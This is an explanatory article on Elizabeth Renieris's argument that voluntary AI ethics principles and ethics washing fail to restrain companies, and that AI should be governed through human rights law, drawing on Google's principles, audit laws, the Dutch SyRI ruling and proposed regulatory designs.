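# Elizabeth Renieris on voluntary AI ethics principles, ethics washing and human rights law

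## Voluntary AI principles, ethics washing and who Elizabeth Renieris is

AI ethics principles are published lists of values, such as fairness or transparency, that an organisation says will guide its work on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, governments and international bodies have issued many of them since about 2016. Organisations adopt these principles voluntarily, and in most cases following them is also voluntary. Elizabeth M. Renieris, a data protection lawyer and a researcher at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that such principles cannot govern AI and that human rights law should. Her argument is part of a wider dispute over whether companies engage in "ethics washing", which means talking about ethics to look responsible or to avoid legislation.

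### The spread of AI ethics principles

Google published one of the best-known lists of AI principles in 2018. In the first principle, it promised to weigh social and economic factors and to proceed where "we believe that the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks". *Ethics guidelines will save us*, from AI Myths, a website that rebuts common claims about AI, asks who would get the benefits and who would bear the harm. The wording leaves Google to decide. Google also promised to keep its AI under "appropriate human direction and control". Amnesty International's *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019) objects that this promise appears to cover the company's products but not its operations, and to apply on the company's own terms.

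Governments draw up similar lists together. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019. Their headings include inclusive growth and well-being, respect for the rule of law and human rights, transparency, and robustness, according to *Examples of international principles*, a side-by-side listing by Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission. Other lists come from mixed groups. The European Commission appointed 52 experts from industry, universities and civil society, who published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The Partnership on AI, which includes technology companies and non-profit organisations, has a list of "tenets".

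The usual measure of the boom is a review of existing ethics guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The three researchers, based at ETH Zurich, found 84 documents and 88% of them had been released after 2016, so most were written within about three years. Among earlier efforts, Burri (2022), in *New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, picks out the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Stanford University launched in 2014.

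Private companies produced 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies 18. Universities and research institutes wrote nine, and intergovernmental or supranational organisations eight. The rest came from non-profits, professional societies, industry alliances and other groups, including one federation of trade unions and one political party. Issuers in the United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the documents. No African or South American country had a document of its own, so any global agreement in the documents is among richer countries.

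The 84 documents Jobin and colleagues counted included the principles of Google, Microsoft and IBM, but also national AI strategies, a research report on malicious uses of AI, and the Toronto Declaration, in which Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now set out how the right to equality applies to machine learning. Only 24 were addressed to the issuer's own members, employees or similar insiders. The total of 84 is a better measure of how much organisations were publishing about AI ethics than of how many had promised to do anything.

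The documents largely name the same values. Transparency appears in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47, though no value appears in all of them. But issuers mean different things by the same word. Some use transparency to mean disclosing source code, while others use it to mean explaining how they use data or admitting a system's limitations. Jobin and colleagues also noticed that data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. This difference matters because an independent audit lets an outsider check the company's work, whereas a technical fix usually leaves the checking to the company.

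More lists of principles appeared after the count closed. An inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, had passed 160 entries by the time AI Myths described it. A Harvard study of 36 sets of principles found eight recurring themes, but its researchers thought a set of principles on its own was "unlikely to be more than gently persuasive". Chatham House, the London policy institute, judged that the number and overlap of the lists had caused more confusion than clarity, and that some of the values in them were too abstract to use in governance.

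### Soft law and binding law

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for standards that guide conduct but that no court can enforce. One example is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted on 23 November 2021. Its wording is strong even though it is not enforceable. According to CEDEM's *From Bold Statements to Practice*, a Ukrainian review of AI regulation, the text recommends prohibiting mass surveillance and social scoring, the practice of rating citizens on their behaviour. A government that ignores this advice may face criticism, but nobody can take it to court for breaching the Recommendation.

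Binding law is a set of rules that courts or regulators can enforce against people and organisations whether or not they agreed to them. An example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Under the GDPR, a company that mishandles personal data can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the people whose data it mishandled can sue for compensation.

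Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, but resolutions of the United Nations Human Rights Council are not binding. The Council adopted a resolution on AI without a vote on 6 October 2026. Yuval Shany, a law professor, describes it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* as the Council's first on AI and human rights. Anyone who proposes to replace ethics with human rights therefore has to say which human rights instruments they mean and whom those bind.

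### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible, or to delay regulation, without changing conduct. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which refers to misleading claims about a company's environmental record. It was in use by 2018, when the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner put it in the title of an essay on ethics as an escape from regulation. It became widely known the following year through Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who had sat on the European Commission's expert group. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), Edward Harcourt, interim director of the Oxford institute where Renieris is a researcher, writes that most people now know the term, and warns that criticising AI can become a way of hiding our own responsibility for the values it embodies.

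Metzinger's *Ethics washing made in Europe* carried weight because he had helped to write the guidelines it attacked. He called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document of its kind in the world. In extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted, he complained that the guidelines were "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was nonsense, since only people can be trustworthy. He believed its real function was to develop future markets, with ethics debates serving as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. According to AI Myths, he thought the guidelines were weak because industry had dominated the group that wrote them.

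Critics who speak of ethics washing may be making either of two charges, and each needs its own evidence.

One charge is that the principles are a show. *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024), a review of the research, defines the practice roughly as misleading communication that creates an impression of ethical AI when no substantive ethical theory, argument or application is in place, or no ethicists are involved. To test the charge, one would check inside the organisation whether the principles ever changed a product, stopped a contract or gave somebody the power to say no. The definition fits Metzinger's own case awkwardly, because he and other ethicists were involved in Brussels, and he described something closer to ethicists losing an argument.

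The other charge is that principles serve to delay or weaken law. The evidence for this lies outside the company, in lobbying and in what legislatures do. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former AI ethics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom AI Myths quotes, made the charge most carefully. Ochigame distinguished between no legal regulation, moderate regulation, which requires technical adjustments that reduce profit only slightly, and restrictive regulation, which curbs or bans a technology. On this account, the industry is content with either of the first two, and talk of "ethical AI" helps it avoid the third. A company could sincerely believe in its principles and still use them this way, so proof of good faith would not refute the charge.

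The timing of the boom in ethical principles suggests a link to fear of regulation, but it proves little. AI Myths points out that enthusiasm and funding for the principles coincided with that fear, but concedes that it is hard to say with certainty what caused the rise. Jobin and colleagues reported only that others had questioned whether companies were using such documents to avoid regulation altogether. In Europe, the expert group's guidelines did not prevent legislation. The European Commission proposed a binding AI law two years after they were published, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that the resulting AI Act refers to them. We cannot know whether the law would have come sooner, or been stricter, without the guidelines.

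Schultz and colleagues report that the growth of ethics washing has led critics to see AI ethics as trivial, and that this may lead to "ethics bashing", or dismissing ethics altogether because companies have misused it. AI Myths is hostile to guidelines but does not dismiss ethics altogether. It objects to ethics as a substitute for regulation, but not to ethics as a working practice in which the people building a system stop to think about its effects.

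### Elizabeth Renieris

Renieris came to this dispute from legal practice. She studied at Harvard College, where Mark Zuckerberg was a classmate, and took a law degree at Vanderbilt University. In *Starting Now On Technology Ethics*, a 2021 podcast interview from MIT Sloan Management Review, she says she then spent a couple of years in the general counsel's office of the US Department of Homeland Security. This was more than a decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and she was struck by how much of the emergency infrastructure from that time was still in place. She concludes that measures brought in for an emergency often become permanent, and she applies this lesson to technology.

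In 2012 Renieris moved to London for a master's degree in law at the London School of Economics and, "accidentally" as she puts it, began working on the first draft of what became the GDPR. The work introduced her to the advertising technology and financial technology industries. After reading the paper that launched Bitcoin, she also became known as a blockchain lawyer, and she went on to work in-house at start-ups in Silicon Valley and elsewhere. She says she kept meeting "unsavory, unethical behavior", which reminded her of Zuckerberg "scraping faces" of her fellow students at Harvard. She thought part of the trouble was that technologists, lawyers and policymakers were talking past one another, so in late 2017 she started Hackylawyer, a consultancy meant to translate between them.

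Through Hackylawyer, she advised organisations including the World Bank, the UK Parliament and the European Commission. By January 2021 she held fellowships at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Elizabeth M. Renieris appointed founding director of the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics*. Her next job was founding director of the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, which IBM funds. The lab was to produce practical material such as model legislation and model audits, whereas a traditional research centre would produce journal articles.

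Renieris, a critic of voluntary ethics, spent part of her career running an ethics lab funded by a technology company. Her remarks in the MIT Sloan Management Review interview show how she reconciled the two. She said education "is not a substitute for regulation", but she valued technology ethics because it removed a company's excuse for not thinking about harm until a law forced it to. At that point she wanted companies to apply ethics immediately and laws to follow as soon as possible.

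In October 2021 the Oxford institute appointed her a senior research associate. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab said at the time that her research there would cover digital identity systems that use AI and how to govern them better. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Research Associates* still lists her with that title, as does a 2026 speaker's biography, SXSW London's *Elizabeth Renieris*. The biography also lists her as head of Hackylawyer and, in a newer role, expert-in-residence at the London AI Hub. She no longer runs the Notre Dame lab; Sara Berger of IBM and Megan McDermott of Notre Dame signed its *Tech Ethics Lab Annual Report* for 2025–26 as co-directors. An undated biography from HACKYLAWYER also lists her as a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The SXSW biography omits CIGI, which is weak evidence that the fellowship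 has ended.

Her main texts and interviews on ethics, regulation and rights are these:

- *Starting Now On Technology Ethics* (2021), the podcast interview, in which she also discusses what regulation could require of companies.
- CIGI's *Amid the Hype over Web3, Informed Skepticism Is Critical* (2022), an essay of 14 January 2022. Promoters of a "decentralized" internet had told sceptics to build something better or stop complaining, and she defends criticism as valuable in itself.
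- *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (2022) and *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate* (2023), two reports that she wrote with David Kiron and Steven Mills for MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group. Their subject is the responsible AI programme, meaning a company's internal policies, staff and checks for managing the harms of its AI.
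- *Beyond Data: Reclaiming Human Rights at the Dawn of the Metaverse* (MIT Press, 2023), her book, which argues for building the governance of technology on people's rights instead of on rules about data.

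## Renieris's case that voluntary principles do not restrain companies

Renieris gave her fullest public account of AI ethics principles on the Singularity podcast *How Data Distracts Us From Human Rights* in February 2023, the month her book came out. She said that over ten years, governments, companies, academics, civil society and mixed groups of stakeholders had published 150 or perhaps 200 sets of principles, each slightly different. In her view, they were "all kind of dancing around" things that human rights law already contains, without starting from that law. She thought the decade had given private industry a lot of time, while the technology developed far enough to raise more doubts about whether anyone could govern it.

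The passage is short, and she gives most of her reasoning about companies while discussing other subjects. She does not use the phrase "ethics washing" or say outright that nobody can enforce the principles, either in the podcast or in her 2021 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review. She also does not accuse companies in general of insincerity. In 2021 she thought some of them "actually want to do the right thing" but answer to shareholders and quarterly reports. She complains about delay, which is closer to Ochigame's charge that talk of ethics holds off strict regulation than to the charge that the principles are for show.

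### Who writes the principles and who interprets them

Most of the documents that Jobin and colleagues counted came from bodies other than companies, and Renieris does not say that companies wrote all the principles. Who wrote the principles matters most when a company writes them for itself, as Google did, because the company then also decides what they mean and whether it has kept them.

In *Beyond Data*, Renieris makes a related argument that companies refashion the right to privacy "in their own image", as a technical exercise in keeping data secure and confidential. A company that does this well can then do almost anything else with the data. Companies can also get around the rules by using synthetic data, artificial records generated to resemble real ones, for purposes the law would forbid if the records were personal data. She expects the same problem with any governance built around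 data or a specific technology, because the commercial interests that control the technology will also shape the rules.

The argument extends easily to AI ethics principles, though she does not make the connection there. "Fairness" is at least as open to interpretation as "privacy", and a company that publishes a fairness principle usually has no regulator to dispute how it interprets the term. But her main example is the GDPR, which is binding law with large fines. If companies can strip the GDPR of its substance, making a rule binding is not enough to restrain them, and principles must have some problem besides being voluntary.

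Others address enforcement more directly than Renieris does. Chatham House notes that courts offer no remedies for breaches of ethical principles, and that ethics may reduce support for regulation. Amnesty International quotes Ben Wagner's description of ethics as "the new 'industry self-regulation'". It accepts that ethical guidelines are useful when they set a higher standard than existing rights protections, but objects to companies using them to lower that standard.

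A partial exception is that the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. It has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and could in theory do the same with a published AI principle. But privacy policies often contain specific promises, such as not to sell users' email addresses. It would be much harder to prove that Google had broken its promise to proceed only where it believed that benefits substantially exceeded risks. A company can also withdraw a promise before acting against it.

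### How companies gain time

Renieris thinks companies gain time from new legislation as well as from ethics principles, so unlike many critics of self-regulation, she does not count every new AI law as progress. In the podcast she says it is often in corporations' interest to ask for new laws, because this delays their having to comply with existing ones. She would rather see courts and regulators apply the law they have. If an app provides banking services, it should meet the standards for banking, and if an AI hiring tool discriminates, discrimination law should apply to it.

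In a CIGI essay, which The Walrus reprinted as *Claims That AI Productivity Will Save Us Are Neither New, nor True*, Renieris also objects to enthusiasts who cite future productivity gains as a reason for lenient governance. One example is the investment firm ARK Invest's forecast that AI software could add $56 trillion in value worldwide within eight years. She responds with the history of household appliances. Washing machines let people do laundry more often, standards of cleanliness rose, and women's household labour did not fall.

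The essay is relevant to Google's promise to weigh benefits against risks, although it does not mention the company's principles. A company that believes forecasts like ARK's will nearly always conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Audits and the 2021 interview

The most testable part of Renieris's case concerns audits. In 2021 she asked what incentive a company had to audit its algorithms and be open about the result, and answered "None." She said a company might privately want an independent audit to help manage risk. But a company that discloses bias in its own product invites lawsuits and bad headlines, while a competitor that hasn't done an audit has no findings to disclose.

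Her remedy was "process-oriented" regulation, which requires a procedure, such as an audit, without dictating what the product must do. She expected most companies to carry out audits if a law required them. She also suggested looking at the expertise of company boards and the share structures that leave one or two people in control of some Silicon Valley companies.

New York City has since tried something like this with Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent bias audit and post a summary of the results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Some of the other 373 may not have had to post anything, because the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision. In practice, employers judge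 for themselves whether their tools do, which can make a duty to audit nearly as easy to avoid as a voluntary principle.

Renieris herself had reservations about New York City's approach. In the 2023 podcast, she gave its hiring rules as an example of legislators writing new law for a technology when the harm was the same with or without it. This is in tension with her earlier call for audit laws, and she does not explain how she reconciles the two.

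In the 2021 interview she also defended technology ethics as a reason not to wait for the law, though she did not want individuals to be solely responsible for reducing harm. She thought so much material was available that building AI without considering its effects was "more than negligent", and almost reckless. When her interviewer brought up food regulation, she observed that the authorities had acted on imperfect knowledge, got the dietary guidelines wrong and revised them. She wanted the same willingness in technology to act early and correct mistakes.

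Renieris's view of principles hardened. In 2021 she listed them among the materials that people in the industry could use to educate themselves, and by 2023 she was saying that they had bought companies time. She still supported voluntary effort, though. In 2024 she and her co-authors Kiron and Mills asked a panel of experts whether codes of conduct and standards were aligned enough across countries for global companies to implement responsible AI. In the extract that Data Privacy Brasil published as *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies*, 72% of the panel said they were not. Several panellists saw broad agreement on principles but little on definitions or practice. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore said that terms such as fairness, safety and transparency still lacked agreed definitions. As the title suggests, Renieris, Kiron and Mills did not accept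 this as a reason for companies to hold back.

### Google's principles under pressure

Google is a good test of whether a company's own rules restrain it, because its AI principles included a list of things it would not do. Google had been helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven, and thousands of employees signed a letter of protest. Google said it would not renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published the principles. The list covered weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

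For a time the principles seem to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. It also said that parts of the contract fell outside its existing government certifications, so the principles may have cost it less than the contract's full value. That December it said it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition through its cloud service until it had worked through policy questions. Decisions like these are some evidence against the view that voluntary principles never restrain companies.

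In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), whose eight members were to advise on the hard questions its principles raised. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. Because the dispute was about who sat on ATEAC, it does not show whether a working council would have restrained Google. But the council could only have given advice, and Google had picked its members and could close it at any time.

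In February 2025 Google removed the list of excluded uses. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that would support national security, among other goals. In the revised principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out any specific use.

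This episode supports Renieris's case better than ATEAC does. The exclusions stood for more than six years, and then Google dropped them without needing anyone's permission. Legislatures can repeal laws too, but they have to vote, whereas Google only had to publish a blog post. Google also did not have to hear objections from the people the exclusions might have protected.

### Fifteen guidelines judged by human rights standards

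In *Emerging Consensus on 'Ethical AI'* (2021), Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and Elizabeth Gibbons reviewed 15 voluntary guidelines that they had selected as the strongest on human rights and on global health. They judged them by three human rights principles (equality, participation and accountability) and also looked at how the guidelines treated the right to privacy.

About half of the 15 guidelines were based on international human rights law and included the main principles, though even these could have explained more fully how to put them into practice. The guidelines based on ethics instead were especially weak on accountability, often substituting transparency for it, and did not cover enforcement or giving people a say. They mentioned human rights but dealt seriously only with privacy, and Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons thought the human rights language obscured the lack of enforceable standards.

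Renieris makes a similar complaint about technology policy in general, saying in the podcast that policymakers have narrowed more than thirty human rights to two, privacy and free expression. As a result, discrimination and exclusion get too little attention, and economic, social and cultural rights hardly come up.

Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons chose guidelines that were likely to do well, so a random sample would probably have done worse. However, they studied the texts and did not examine how the organisations behaved. A guideline with no enforcement clause may still change what engineers build, and an organisation may ignore an excellent one. Their review therefore supports the claim that the principles lack means of enforcement more firmly than the claim that they have no effect.

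### IBM's money and the reports with Boston Consulting Group

One can object that Renieris worked inside the system she criticises. IBM committed $20 million over ten years to the lab she went on to direct, according to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *About Us*. The lab's account of its history, written partly in IBM's voice, gives the motive as a concern that new technologies risked losing the public's trust and that industry "must prove to the world that we can be responsible". A critic could fairly call that a plan to look responsible, though a company that meant to be responsible and wanted people to know would write the same thing.

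Renieris mentioned the funding at the start of the 2021 interview and described her own post as a Notre Dame faculty appointment. She also said that companies had no incentive to publish audits and that the law should intervene. This is some evidence that the funding did not stop her from speaking freely, but it is not very strong, because IBM had called for some regulation of AI in 2020 and the share structures she criticised were those of other companies. Funding can also influence which subjects a lab takes up, and the interview does not show whether it did here. The funding does not determine whether her argument is right, but it is a reason to check the argument against independent evidence.

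Her work with Boston Consulting Group (BCG) is harder to reconcile with her argument, since responsible AI programmes are also largely voluntary. Her co-author Steven Mills is BCG's chief AI ethics officer and guides clients as they design such programmes, according to the author notes in Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2022), *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*. BCG can therefore sell its services to companies that decide their programmes are inadequate. The report's definition of responsible AI, as given by BCG (2022), also includes a commercial condition. It describes a framework for ensuring that AI serves individuals and society "while still achieving transformative business impact", but does not cover cases in which a company must choose between the two.

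The report's findings nevertheless help her case. It drew on a panel of more than 25 AI experts and a survey of 1,093 executives from organisations with revenues above $100 million a year, in 22 industries and 96 countries. According to the press release reprinted as Digiworld's *Responsible AI*, 84% of executives believed that responsible AI should be on top management's agenda, but only 25% had comprehensive programmes in place. Nearly a quarter told Renieris and colleagues that their organisation had experienced an AI failure, a term that covered anything from a technical lapse to an outcome that put people at risk. *Why Top Management Should Focus on Responsible AI*, an earlier article by Kiron, Renieris and Mills from the same project, reported that 82% of managers thought the subject belonged on the agenda and half said it was already there. That gap is smaller, but putting the subject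 on the agenda is easier than having a comprehensive programme.

All of these figures come from executives describing their own companies. A company that does not monitor its AI will have few failures to report, so the true number of failures is probably higher. Executives also have reason to describe a modest programme as comprehensive. The figures do not separate companies that had published AI ethics principles from those that had not, so we cannot use them to judge whether publishing principles affected conduct. They do show a gap between approval and action. If 84% approved and only 25% had a comprehensive programme, then at least 59% of the executives favoured giving responsible AI top management's attention but worked at companies without a comprehensive programme.

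## Her proposal to govern AI through human rights law

Renieris wants courts and legislators to close this gap between approval and action by starting from the human rights people already have. She came to this view through about 15 years of work in data protection, a field she thinks went wrong.

### The argument of *Beyond Data*

*Beyond Data* opens with the website Zuckerberg made at Harvard for rating the looks of female students, using photographs he had scraped from their halls' web pages. A data protection lawyer would ask how he obtained the photographs and whether anyone had consented. Renieris told the Singularity podcast that what stayed with her was the indignity, which the legal categories she later worked with did not capture. Her first chapter, as quoted by IET, begins with the complaint that after half a century of protecting data "we have largely forgotten to protect people".

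In her summary of the book, Renieris starts in 1948, when the Universal Declaration of Human Rights made privacy a fundamental right. This right protected a zone around a person's body, home, family and correspondence, and other freedoms depended on it. In the 1970s legislators responded to computers with narrower laws about data. Legislators assumed that known organisations kept records in identifiable databases for stated purposes, so people could control their records once they were notified. Renieris thinks sensors and machine learning have destroyed those conditions. Few companies can map their own data flows, and she admits she struggles to manage her own privacy settings.

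Laws of this kind let a company treat privacy as a matter of keeping data secure, which overlooks harms from how the data is used. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that facial recognition at the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid had wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched or ejected them. Perfect encryption of the images would not have helped those customers. The Commission obtained a five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of the technology under a general prohibition of unfair business practices that Congress passed in 1938. The case supports Renieris's view that old laws can deal with new technology.

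She prefers human rights to rules about a particular technology because rights belong to people, whatever device or software is involved. For example, some lawyers want new rights to protect the mind from devices that read brain activity, but she would first see how well the existing right to freedom of thought protects it.

Renieris does not think human rights treaties are enough on their own to govern AI. She describes rights and constitutions as a foundation, with laws above them and detailed rules above those, and she expects the detailed rules to change as technology does. She also wants some measures to apply before harm occurs, such as safety standards, closer scrutiny of mergers and bans on certain technologies.

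The GDPR is already based on a human right, which is a difficulty for her argument. Chatham House traces the regulation to the right to protection of personal data in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If companies reduced the GDPR to a technical exercise anyway, basing a law on human rights is not enough to prevent this. Renieris answers that data protection has become separated from the other rights. That may be so, but much then depends on how legislators and regulators turn rights into rules.

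### From data protection to AI ethics

Renieris herself moves from data to AI ethics in a brief podcast remark that the principles circle around human rights law. She also welcomes growing calls to use existing rights as the foundation instead. But she does not explicitly connect this with her account of how companies hollowed out privacy.

Her complaint that data laws protect the wrong thing doesn't apply to principles about fairness or dignity, because those are about people, but her worry about who decides what the words mean still applies.

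Kate Jones, a lawyer who wrote a study of AI and human rights for Chatham House, gives an example of what the law can add. In 2019 researchers found that software used in US hospitals referred Black patients to specialised care less often than white patients. The software used each patient's predicted future costs as a measure of illness, but hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients. In human rights law, this is indirect discrimination, which means treating people alike in a way that disadvantages a protected group without an objective justification. A company could call the software fair because patients with the same predicted costs received the same treatment, but under human rights law it would have to justify using cost to measure illness.

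Few sets of AI principles use such definitions. Jones reports that many do not mention human rights at all, and that of those that do, only about 15% use them as a framework.

### Whom human rights law binds

More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that requires them to respect the rights in it and to protect people from companies and others who would violate those rights. But the treaty places no duties on companies themselves, so nobody can sue Google for breaching it.

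States' duty to protect can still affect companies indirectly. A Romanian company read private messages that one of its engineers, Bogdan Bărbulescu, had sent from a work account, and dismissed him in 2007. He lost in the Romanian courts, then took Romania to the European Court of Human Rights in a case to which the company was not a party. In 2017 the court held that Romania had violated his right to privacy because its courts had not properly weighed his interests against his employer's.

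This route depends on what each state has committed to. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. Most of the leading AI companies are based in these two countries. The United States also has not ratified the companion treaty on economic, social and cultural rights, the rights that Renieris thinks technology policy neglects most.

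The main international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company should find out how its work affects people's rights, act on what it finds, report the results and help to put right any harm it has caused. Chatham House notes that this responsibility extends to everyone a company affects, in any country. But the Guiding Principles are soft law, which means they are not legally binding.

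The effect of Renieris's proposal depends heavily on whether companies or states adopt human rights as the standard. If only companies did, they would be replacing one voluntary list with another. The new list would be clearer, and outsiders could more easily tell when a company had fallen short, but they still could not make it comply. If states wrote human rights into national law, companies would have to obey, but the force would come from those laws and whoever enforced them. Renieris does not discuss this difference in the podcast, but she describes rights as a foundation for more detailed laws, which suggests that she wants states to legislate.

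The European Union has tried to make part of the Guiding Principles compulsory. A 2024 directive requires very large companies to check for human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. Jones had expected the proposal to be "transformative", but the EU has since narrowed and postponed the directive.

### SyRI and the proportionality test

A Dutch case from 2020 shows what human rights law can do when the defendant is a state. It concerned SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), which the government used to look for fraud in welfare, taxes and employment. Dutch law allowed the authorities to combine 17 categories of data, including people's jobs, fines, debts, property and education. Software compared the records with a secret risk model and flagged people for possible investigation.

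Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state. The District Court of The Hague judged SyRI under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It used the proportionality test, the legal test of whether a measure that limits a right has a lawful basis and a legitimate aim, and goes no further than necessary. The reasoning ran as follows:

1. The court asked whether SyRI limited a right at all. It did, because the state was linking large amounts of personal data and keeping a record of the people it flagged.
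2. The measure needed a basis in law. Parliament had passed a statute, but the claimants said it was too vague for people to foresee how the state would use their data. The court left this point open because SyRI failed the test anyway.
3. The aim had to be legitimate. The court accepted that fighting fraud was, since a welfare state depends on public money going to the right people.
4. The limit on privacy had to be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Here SyRI failed. The state would not disclose the risk model, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to it, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how it worked. The state did not automatically tell people that it had flagged them. It had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court could not rule out discrimination against poorer people or those with a migrant background.

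The court held that this law had too few safeguards and declared the relevant provisions not binding, but it did not forbid using algorithms to detect fraud. The government did not appeal. The treaty was essential to the result because the Dutch constitution bars courts from reviewing whether an act of parliament is constitutional but allows them to set one aside when it conflicts with a treaty.

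A list of ethics principles would have included much the same standards. The Netherlands had endorsed the OECD's AI principles in May 2019, nine months before the judgment. Under these principles, AI systems should be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge decisions that affect them, and SyRI was not. But the ministry could have answered that secrecy was needed to protect public funds, and the OECD principles have no procedure for settling such a conflict. Nobody could have sued the ministry for violating them. Public criticism might have persuaded it to give way, but the government kept defending SyRI until it lost in court.

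SyRI is a favourable case for Renieris because a state ran it. If an insurer had built something similar, its customers could not have sued it under Article 8 and would have had to rely on the GDPR or discrimination law. The victory was also limited, because in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law that opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI", which allows public bodies and some companies to pool data to fight fraud and organised crime.

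### Two fuller designs

In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (2019), Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna offer a way to put companies under similar scrutiny. They prefer human rights to ethics codes partly because courts have a method for settling conflicts between rights and a large body of rulings to draw on. Most ethics codes don't mention such conflicts, and those that do offer little advice beyond asking an ethics expert.

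Their proposal would legally require the developers and operators of an AI system to show a regulator that it respects human rights. They borrow the idea from the "safety case" used in offshore oil drilling. An oil company must identify the major hazards, explain how it will control them and persuade the regulator that its plan is good enough. The regulator can reject the plan, and later checks that the controls work. The company also has a general duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable to control hazards, so it cannot use completed paperwork as a defense.

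While designing a high-risk system, an AI developer would have to consult the people it might affect. If the system would disproportionately interfere with their rights, the developer would have to redesign or abandon it. After release, the operator would keep logs that outside experts could audit, and would record and review harmful incidents. The regulator could investigate and punish. It could also require a licence for especially sensitive systems, such as facial recognition for government use in public places.

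This would give companies the enforceable duties that the Guiding Principles lack. Yeung and colleagues admit it would be hard. They expect engineers could build in some protection for privacy, fair procedure and equal treatment, but think protecting freedom of expression, conscience and association would be "fiendishly difficult". They also accept that human rights do not cover everything people value.

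Renieris's criticism of the GDPR suggests another risk, that companies would learn to produce the right documents without changing much. The general duty is meant to prevent this, but it would work only if the regulator had enough money and expertise to challenge what companies told it.

Jones's less detailed design, published by Chatham House, divides AI governance into standards, processes for meeting them and remedies for breaches. She argues that human rights law provides a baseline for all three. She relies more than Yeung and colleagues do on existing courts and regulators, such as Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission. These bodies would need new skills, including statistics, because a person who receives a personalised decision from an AI system often cannot see how other people fared.

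Jones also warns against expecting human rights law to produce bans. She thinks facial recognition can be lawful if there are good safety or security reasons for it and the operator limits it properly, though many campaigners say that all facial recognition violates human rights. A proportionality test will sometimes favour the company or the police.

### How far the law has moved

The Human Rights Council's resolution 63/15 of October 2026, co-sponsored by thirteen states, links the Guiding Principles to AI. According to Shany's account for the Institute for Ethics in AI, it affirms that international law applies to the design and use of AI, and calls on businesses and states to assess AI's effects on human rights. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. It does not bind states or companies.

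The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a dedicated AI law and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In its announcement of 14 September, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee also called for bans on some uses, advance approval for other high-risk systems, and duties for companies at every stage of the supply chain. These recommendations to the government are not binding.

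The committee's findings pose a problem for Renieris's preference for existing law. The committee found that British laws apply to AI mainly once it is in use, so the organisations using a system bear responsibility, while its developers can pass on liability. Regulators cannot test a system before release or stop one that is too dangerous. The committee's proposals closely resemble the design by Yeung and colleagues, but they are not independent support for that design, because Karen Yeung was the committee's special adviser.

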